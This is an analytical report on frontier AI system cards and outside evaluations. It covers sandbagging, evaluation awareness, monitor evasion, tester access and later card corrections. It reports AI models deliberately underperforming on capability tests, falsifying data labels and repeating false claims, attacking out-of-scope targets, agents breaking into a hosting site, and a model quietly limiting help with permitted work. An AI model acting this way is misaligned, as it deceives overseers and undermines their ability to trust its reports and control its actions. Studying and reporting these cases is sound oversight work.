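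On three of these tests, the conclusion would change only if Astra had hidden a lot of ability. The virus-shell test is the closest, but its score has hardly changed since GPT-5.5, and sandbagging does not explain that very well. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, scored 0.534. It would be odd for four models to hide their ability and all score nearly the same.

The conclusion on AI self-improvement is harder to check. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments (78.05%). OpenAI says this was below its threshold for High and that debugging research is "not fully solved". Six of the 41 tasks involve finding misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments in past experiments. A misaligned model would have the clearest motive to fail those six on purpose, and deliberate failures might look the same as ordinary ones.

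These tests have some protection that the biology tests lack. OpenAI's staff use the model in their own research, so a model hiding its research ability would have to do so in daily work as well as on the test. A few hidden points on a test would be easy to miss, but it would be much harder to conceal an ability to do most of a researcher's job from hundreds of researchers who wanted the help.

OpenAI connects sandbagging to capability tests only in general terms. In the monitoring section, it warns that a misaligned model could sandbag to appear less capable on critical tests, "leading to a false sense of safety". It doesn't mention sandbagging in the capability section, where it uses such tests to place Astra below two thresholds. The lower-bound statement there covers only what the testers might have failed to do, not deliberate underperformance by the model.

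OpenAI's framework lets testers deal with sandbagging by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. But the only upper bound in the Astra card is the refusal-adjusted score, which still counts deliberately wrong answers as wrong.

OpenAI could have addressed this with a sentence in the capability section explaining why it thought Astra had not sandbagged the biology tests, or how far below a threshold a score had to be before undetected sandbagging stopped mattering. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI added on 22 September, also reports no sandbagging test, though it covers several tests of whether the model can evade monitors. In the appendix, GPT-6 Sol scores 0.8 points below the 80% threshold on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology anyway, so sandbagging by a point or two would not have changed that classification.

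### Ability on instruction and use without it

OpenAI replies that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. Such tests show what the model can do when asked, but not that it underperforms without being told to. OpenAI adds that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, which made the company confident enough to release it.

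The distinction is sound, and some evidence suggests that Astra rarely uses such abilities unprompted. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Falsifying labels and sabotaging research differ from sandbagging on a capability test, but a model that does one might well do the others.

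The reply is weaker as a defence of the capability scores. It depends on OpenAI not having seen unprompted sandbagging, which OpenAI has just said it probably couldn't detect reliably. The alignment tests that support the reply are also weaker evidence because Astra often mentioned being tested in them. Two earlier models, o1 and GPT-5, underperformed without being told to, when testers gave them only a goal and a reason to expect that a good score would interfere with it.

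Those situations were artificial, and most capability tests don't include a document threatening to remove the model's skills. But a model that has read about AI safety could infer on its own that a high score on a weapons test leads to restrictions. Nobody has shown that Astra reasons this way. OpenAI's evidence supports, at most, the claim that unprompted sandbagging is probably uncommon. It doesn't establish that sandbagging had no effect on the results.

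OpenAI says that if monitoring kept getting worse at a similar rate in future models, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It also says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit.

### The dispute over GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores

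OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, eleven weeks after its predecessor. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review on his blog, thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

The biology results were mixed. Scores fell slightly on OpenAI's own tests for the High threshold but rose slightly overall on its tests for Critical. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. Two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats. SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions.

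Mowshowitz thought the best explanation was that the model had detected it was being tested and was "less inclined to do well at these tasks". He said this was effectively sandbagging, "whether or not that was a conscious choice". He also saw signs of possible sandbagging in the model's answers to SecureBio and in some of its work for AISI. An unconscious disinclination would count as sandbagging under OpenAI's broader definition if the model did better in real use, but not under the narrow definition, which requires an intent to score badly.

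His explanation fits the disagreement between testers, since a model might recognise one group's tests and not another's. It also fits the contrast between GPT-6.2 Astra's reported gains in ordinary science and its slightly worse results on questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists. It reports a new high on an index that includes interpreting real biological data, and a gain of nine percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work.

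Refusals could produce the same pattern. OpenAI said it had adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much refusals could change between versions. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests on a test of evading DNA-order screening, unlike earlier models in the same set-up. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test.

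When a test counts refusals as correct, a model that refuses less can score lower. On the tacit-knowledge test, counting refusals as correct put GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score almost four points above its accuracy on the questions it answered. A model with the same knowledge that refused nothing would probably lose those points and would seem worse at biology. Whether this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra depends on how often it refused on each test.

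The tests themselves may also partly explain the slight falls in scores. In September, OpenAI thought that better models might no longer score higher on two of its four tests for High, and it was considering retiring those two. On a test of 60 questions, two extra mistakes lower the score by more than three percentage points, so a slight fall needs no special cause.

Mixed results had occurred before. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra set records on virology troubleshooting but scored 61.6% on another biology test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. Testers also disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, with AISI placing the model at the frontier and the security firm Irregular seeing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Different tests measure different skills, and a new model rarely improves equally at all of them.

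Some of the evidence counts against sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it also met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model trying to look harmless would have had good reason to hide those abilities too. Astra also did slightly better on the biology tests for the more dangerous threshold and slightly worse on those for the less dangerous one, while a model sandbagging strategically would want the reverse. This evidence counts less against Mowshowitz's weaker claim that the model wasn't inclined to try.

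Apollo Research's work on GPT-5 also suggests caution about linking test awareness to bad behaviour, because a pattern across several tests can easily give a misleading impression of motive. Apollo first reported that GPT-5 was less likely to act covertly when it mentioned an alignment test. Closer analysis traced this to differences between the test environments, and found no significant relationship within most of them. However, GPT-5 is a much older model, and Apollo could count only awareness that the model put into words.

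OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold in biology, the same level as its predecessor. The card lists the results from Sequitur and SecureBio, including Sequitur's large improvements, under "Additional informational assessments", separate from the tests OpenAI used to assess High and Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology, though he wasn't confident, and said he would have worried more if it hadn't already been Critical in cybersecurity.

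Sandbagging could explain these scores, but so could refusals, worn-out tests and real differences between skills. A more direct test would take SecureBio's version of the model, which had no biological safeguards, and ask it dangerous and harmless biology questions that experts had matched for difficulty. If it did much worse on the dangerous questions without refusing them, Mowshowitz's explanation would be considerably more likely.

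## What outside testers said their results could not show

Before a major release, developers usually also give the model to outside organisations to run their own tests. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception and sabotage, and METR mostly measures how much a model can do by itself. AISI, a British government body, tests hacking ability and willingness to sabotage, among other things. These testers have less reason than the developer to want a reassuring answer, but they depend on the developer for access to the model, time to test it and most of what they know about its training.

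### What testers get before a release

Time is usually short. METR's 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 look generous beside the three days that Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra.

The version of the model that outsiders test also varies. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For o3, testers received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, the company reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). This is better because testers can check whether anything worrying in the earlier version also appears in the later one. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists among its past work tests of an "early" snapshot of Claude Opus 4, "near-final" checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5.

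Access to the chain of thought matters most for tests of what a model tends to do. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it added false labels to some tasks, describing the kind of test or the behaviour the testers wanted. GPT-5 refused more often when a label marked the task as a test of dangerous hacking ability, but its final output rarely mentioned the label's influence. A tester who could read only those outputs might have attributed the refusals to the model's principles. Access still varies. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's. When AISI ran Astra on long simulated hacking tasks through the ordinary user interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

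A system card is the developer's document, so the developer decides how to present outside testers' findings in it. Testers often publish separately, but on terms they have negotiated. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets (carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

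METR partly remedies this by telling readers how redactions affected its argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR states near the top that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR read five passages omitted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where such non-public evidence shaped a conclusion. Readers still can't check the evidence, but they can see which conclusions depend on it.

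### Claude Opus 4.6: no formal assessment

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment or misalignment "without substantial further experiments". Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second one on 26 January. Anthropic published the card on 5 February, so Apollo had at most 12 days with the first and 10 with the second. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output very often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo says on its website that it "declined to provide any formal assessment".

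Apollo did not report that it had looked for serious misalignment and found none, although this was true, because it judged that the result would reassure readers more than it should. Apollo also did not claim that the model's awareness of being tested was hiding anything, so its decision does not imply that the model was misaligned.

The passage doesn't specify the further experiments. One possibility is to suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did for the same card. Opus 4.6 then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, at a rate above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate blackmail scenario, the intervention greatly reduced the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, but the rate remained fairly high. So even Anthropic, with full access, could only partly remove the problem that had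 stopped Apollo. Outside testers can't attempt this without access to the model's internal activity, which is much more access than a checkpoint and a readable chain of thought.

Apollo sometimes reports findings even when a model shows high evaluation awareness. In May 2026 it published findings on Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and included Apollo's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and human baselines. That finding concerns ability, and a near-perfect score is hardly weaker evidence of ability if the model knows it is being tested.

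Apollo's list runs to July 2026 but contains no later Anthropic model, and it also omits Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 did, but Apollo had no earlier results of its own to compare with that finding.

### GPT-6 Astra: three days

Seven months later, Apollo faced much the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. It tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" for three days, and on two of them had high-volume access to a checkpoint whose chain of thought it could read. This time Apollo reported figures, but judged that they had little value as evidence.

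In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified nothing in 20,000 control runs, in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI models. When Apollo questioned Astra after the runs with falsified labels, the model sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

Apollo concluded that, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and the testing period was so short, the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The 10,000 runs were enough to show that the true rate in one scenario is almost certainly below 0.3%. But Apollo couldn't establish in three days whether Astra would behave the same way in a situation it took to be real. That would have required building more convincing scenarios, checking whether the model still recognized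 them as tests, and probably starting again several times.

Of Apollo's two responses, the one for Astra is more useful because readers can see the figures and decide how much to discount them. Unlike refusing, however, it risks people quoting "17 of 10,000" without the sentence that follows.

### The AI Security Institute's limits

AISI stated separate limitations for its two sets of results on Astra, the first of which covered alignment. In the simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in about 12% of runs, but it had no access to a real network, and other language models simulated every tool. Astra sometimes spotted genuine mistakes in the simulation. AISI warned that models may act differently outside simulated settings. It also said it had tested only "a small band of undesired behaviors" and could have missed others.

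These limits apply to the bad result as well as the good one, since Astra may have attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly declared parts of a real environment to be simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. A model's belief that a target is fake is therefore a weak safeguard. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs, which suggests that clear instructions are a better one.

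AISI measured two abilities that could help Astra evade a monitor. It estimated that Astra can solve competition mathematics problems with a difficulty of 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. But AISI had not directly tested whether Astra gets past monitors, and it had not been able to complete its agentic tests, in which the model acts over many steps with tools. It made no claim about how well monitoring works on the model overall. It added that some of the mathematics problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the 30.9-minute estimate, and that limited time had kept the analysis shallow.

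AISI therefore measured the skills a model would need for evasion, but not evasion itself. OpenAI's own tests partly fill this gap because they include agentic tasks in which Astra was told to try to get past monitors. AISI's part of the card includes no outside replication of those tests.

### Whether the caveats reach the summaries

Apollo's section on Opus 4.6 begins on page 118 of a card with more than 200 pages, and few people read that far. At the front, Anthropic writes that testing showed Opus 4.6 to be "a well-aligned model", and a few pages later that its "overall safety profile is very good". The abstract lists evaluation awareness among the subjects Anthropic investigated, but neither it nor the introduction mentions that Apollo, an outside tester, thought readers could learn very little from its results. The introduction thanks the external testers "for their assessment", a description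 that fits AISI and the testing company Andon Labs better than Apollo.

In the card's opening summary, Anthropic warns that "confidently ruling out" its capability thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult. The summary omits a doubt about test awareness that Anthropic raises elsewhere in the card. In a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic calls the model's improved awareness score "confounded" by internal and external analysis suggesting that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so.

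The caveat was even less prominent in a later document. In a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) lists external testing among the grounds for this claim. Listing it is literally accurate, and Anthropic also relied on interpretability work and on monitoring of real use, neither of which Apollo had. But Apollo said it couldn't learn much from its tests, so they don't really add evidence either way.

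OpenAI's front summary for Astra does somewhat better. Its third point is that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", and it ends by referring readers to the alignment section for the limits that evaluation awareness places on the results. However, it leaves out Apollo's name and verdict. The summary also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope, but doesn't mention the 60 AISI runs in which it did not. The two findings leave very different impressions but are compatible, because OpenAI was comparing Astra with Sol and AISI reported no figure for Sol on that test.

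The omission matters less for monitoring, because OpenAI already says in the summary that Astra has become harder to monitor. Mentioning AISI's unfinished tests would only have added uncertainty to that unfavourable conclusion. In both cards, the outside testers' caveats that were left out of the summary were the ones that weakened favourable findings.

Apollo's doubt was about evidence from simulated scenarios that the model may recognise, and both developers relied on such evidence too. This weakens an otherwise reasonable defence of the omission, which is that a summary has to leave things out and both developers based their conclusions on much more than a few days of outside testing.

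### The terms of late 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff and a third researcher investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. In a separate pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the testers could not independently disclose that it had done so, as The Straits Times'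 *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
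| METR at Anthropic (six staff) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved employees | Two reports, with their limitations; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
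| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, under OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, selected models, approved employees | Its findings, but not results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons as the work proceeds; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

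The main advance since the summer is that outside testers may comment on redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained. Apollo may explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its own conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it may remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

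OpenAI can also ask for a delay. Its principles for outside assessors, published in September, allow time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is normal in computer security, where early publication helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a test was uninformative, which nobody can exploit. CNA's and Infobae's accounts of Anthropic's terms mention no right to delay METR's publication. Anthropic's less trusted evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval to publish.

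Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected to that list and to the lack of access to staff conversations on Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide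 things.

### Which of the earlier limits the terms remove

They ease the shortage of time more than any other limit. Four months is long enough to build a scenario, find that the model recognizes it as a test, and build a better one, which Apollo could hardly do in three days. Access to several checkpoints should also let assessors measure how a model changed between testing and release, instead of relying on the developer's expectation that the two versions are similar.

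The new access also helps testers avoid the problem of evaluation awareness. One of the four claims Apollo will examine is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and the records of that use come from real work rather than tests. METR's assessment at OpenAI benefits less because it covers a training run, where metagaming also occurs. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

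Sandbagging remains a problem because assessors will be reading records from monitors that, by OpenAI's own account, would probably miss a model that covertly underperformed. Apollo will also examine whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, and may well conclude that it would not. That finding would be valuable, but it would not make a biology test score trustworthy. Better access also doesn't guarantee better elicitation unless an assessor has the time and the mandate to try tools that the developer hasn't.

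It is also uncertain how much of this work will reach the system cards. METR's team had been inside Anthropic for more than three weeks when the company released Claude Mythos 5.2, but METR's published results came from an early version. The arrangement may be part of the reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. At OpenAI, the pilots began too late to inform the GPT-6.2 card, which came out the day after the announcement.

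As thezvi pointed out, none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

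## How much detail the documents gave, and how they were corrected

An outside assessor can ask a developer how it ran a test, but everyone else has to rely on the published document. How much they can learn from it varies by company, and sometimes between tests in the same card.

### Three cards scored against a reporting standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared three cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. They chose OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. All three came out before the standard, so the companies couldn't have written them to satisfy it.

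STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the model's capabilities were elicited, the model's scores, the baseline for comparison and the developer's conclusions. Some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test, so the number used varies. For most tests, two of the three authors independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the results, settled a few disagreements by majority vote, and invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

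OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, the test on errors in laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These counts include criteria that a card met only in part. A card that combined the best example of each practice from all three would have met only 16 of 23, eight of them in full.

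Under three of the criteria, developers should state the exact model version they tested, say which safety measures were active and how they adapted their elicitation, and describe their elicitation techniques in enough detail. None of the three cards earned even partial credit for describing the techniques. With its repeated lower-bound statement, OpenAI warned readers of the o3 card that scores might be too low, but it did not tell them enough about the set-up to judge how likely that was. Reed and colleagues accept that such details might help attackers or competitors, so they suggest that developers show them in full to an independent third party, which could then publicly vouch for the elicitation.

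None of the cards included an example question or said concretely what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

Missing context can change what a score seems to mean. In the o3 card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but a reader who saw equal scores would have had little reason to suspect that o3 had improved in a way the easier format didn't show. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 card came out, which partly excuses OpenAI for not discussing the difference.

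Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than they were. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (The experts had taken the harder format of the virology test, so that comparison flatters the model.)

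The study covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), not red teaming or uplift trials. The same method would therefore exclude the crop-disease exercise that Anthropic later called its strongest evidence about Mythos 5. STREAM also has no criterion for evaluation awareness or sandbagging, so a developer could meet every criterion without mentioning either, and would get no credit for discussing them. The 30-page alignment assessment in the Claude Opus 4 card, for example, covered sandbagging and situational awareness, which STREAM did not score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes that assessment as highly detailed and the first comprehensive one in the industry.

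### Simula's review of the Claude Fable 5 card

A year later, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers didn't test any models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how open the companies were and how much of their reporting outsiders could verify.

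The reviewers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Similar practices are common at other companies. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its model compared with competitors' and about contamination, where test material ends up in the training data. But it left out some details about contamination that it used to disclose.

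Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic quietly reported worse results beneath a reassuring headline. AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise AI safety research tasks. Simula also lists weaker resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and poorer handling of self-harm. It calls this reporting the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence justified.

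The card's executive summary only partly supports this criticism. In it, Anthropic says that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse in some ways. It also reports the best result yet on one outside prompt injection benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline, though the model may have done worse on other tests. The criticism is strongest on AISI's finding, which the summary doesn't mention. The summary describes the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". AISI's alignment results are in a separate section starting on page 129.

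Simula's summary gives the sevenfold ratio but not the rates behind it, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would warrant a very different headline from a rise from 10% to 70%. Whether a headline is too reassuring is also partly a matter of judgment. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regards the problem as industry-wide.

### Five companies compared

The next table covers one recent flagship model from each of five companies. "General" means the developer states a limit without measuring it, and "quantified" means it reports a measurement. A dash means the entry was not rated, so the developer may still have disclosed a limit there.

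| Model | Incomplete elicitation | Version tested | Evaluation awareness | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), June 2026 | — | General | Quantified | Quantified, by an audit of the helpful-only version |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | General, with refusals quantified | General | Quantified | General, as regards the capability scores |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), October 2026 | — | — | Quantified | — |
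| Grok 4.20 (xAI), April 2026 | — | — | — | — |
| Muse Spark (Meta), 2026 | — | — | — | — |

Evaluation awareness is the limit that developers have worked hardest to measure. Anthropic devotes about 14 pages of the Fable 5 card to it and about six to potential sandbagging. Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe differences between model versions in words rather than measurements. Anthropic says in both the Fable 5 and Mythos Preview cards that results come from the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise.

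OpenAI cautions that the scores it gives for older models in the Astra card may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. Policies, graders and test questions also change. To see how much Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, it is therefore better to compare the two scores in the Astra card than to take Sol's score from its own card.

Google's documents have grown the most. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of possible harm "highly uncertain". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is short and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for safety policies. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google said it had expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing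 quickly and the risks called for more transparency.

Thezvi welcomed the long report but thought it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores he couldn't interpret. He also accused Google of switching between two older models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always won the comparison. He thought this was clearest in the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Evaluation awareness was much higher in Argon, and he saw evidence both for and against the idea that this affected the other results.

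xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has a results table with columns for two configurations, labelled "SA" and "MA" (presumably single-agent and multi-agent). Both almost always refused harmful requests in chat. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful multi-step tasks, SA broke the rules 30% of the time, and on AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, 33% of attacks against it succeeded. The MA column is blank for these two tests, the ones on which SA did worst.

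For Meta's Muse Spark, the most informative result so far is the record evaluation awareness that Apollo Research found.

All five companies have since released newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) mentions Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Wonder, and Anthropic and OpenAI both updated their flagships in November.

### Missing and late cards

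Even a card with little detail can be more useful than one published after the model is in wide use. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, although it had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published a card.

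When the card did appear, Kevin Bankston, a specialist in AI governance, called it meagre. Fortune reported that Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Bankston took this to mean that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity. He warned that these versions can behave very differently from the original model.

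Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025. Reed and colleagues scored that version, so their result of 5 out of 19 at best is for a card that Google had had about three months to improve after the model's release.

Other companies did similar things. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, explaining that it was "not a frontier model". Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and detailed as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that safety experts had criticised Meta's card too. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August and describes a model "now available to our customers". In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own card.

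OpenAI's reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card is defensible if a stronger model with a full card is already on the market, since a weaker one may add little risk. But this reasoning applies to a model's capabilities much more than to its tendency to deceive or ignore instructions, because a less capable model can still behave worse.

### What changed after publication

System cards also change after release. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later. The revision clarified which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training and how the honeypot hacking test related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. Readers of the original card had less information for judging whether the model passed a test only because its training included something similar.

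OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures doesn't show the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should weigh the results against the remaining failures, the evidence of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The first caveat applies to any model, but the second refers to specific evidence about Astra.

In the same revision, OpenAI clarified that it measures metagaming only when the model puts it into words. It added examples from the chain of thought and removed a "metric comparison plot", saying this would reduce confusion. The section became easier to understand but lost some of its data. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone outside the company prompted the changes. Critics on LessWrong disputed the same honeypot results, but that isn't enough to show that OpenAI was responding to them.

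On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. It also said it had updated some of the alignment tests, and it gave Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

The reason for the change to the Fable 5 card is easier to trace. In the original version, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's effectiveness on work to develop frontier language models, without telling users when this happened. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* on 10 June, the day after the card was published, and credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a very angry public reaction. On 11 June, Anthropic updated the card to describe a safeguard that passes such requests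 to an Opus model, and its apps tell the user which model answered. Readers' scrutiny of the disclosure seems to have changed both the product and the card.

Two weeks later, on 25 June, Anthropic changed the executive summary's description of the overall risk from misalignment. It had said "low" and now said "very low", to match the detailed assessment in Section 2.4. Anthropic doesn't say who noticed the mismatch. The summary had slightly overstated Anthropic's assessment of the risk for 16 days.

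The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that in September Anthropic rated the new model's alignment risk "low", up from "very low". Someone who had read only the original June summary, which also said "low", would have missed the increase.

The day after it published the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organization that studies the welfare of AI models, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It also removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that actually came from Claude Opus 4.6.

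Change logs show what a company believed on the day of release and what it learned or fixed later. Google's index is less helpful because it gives only one "published or updated" date for each card. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the June date, with no sign that Google had published a shorter card in the spring.

### Completeness, quality and length

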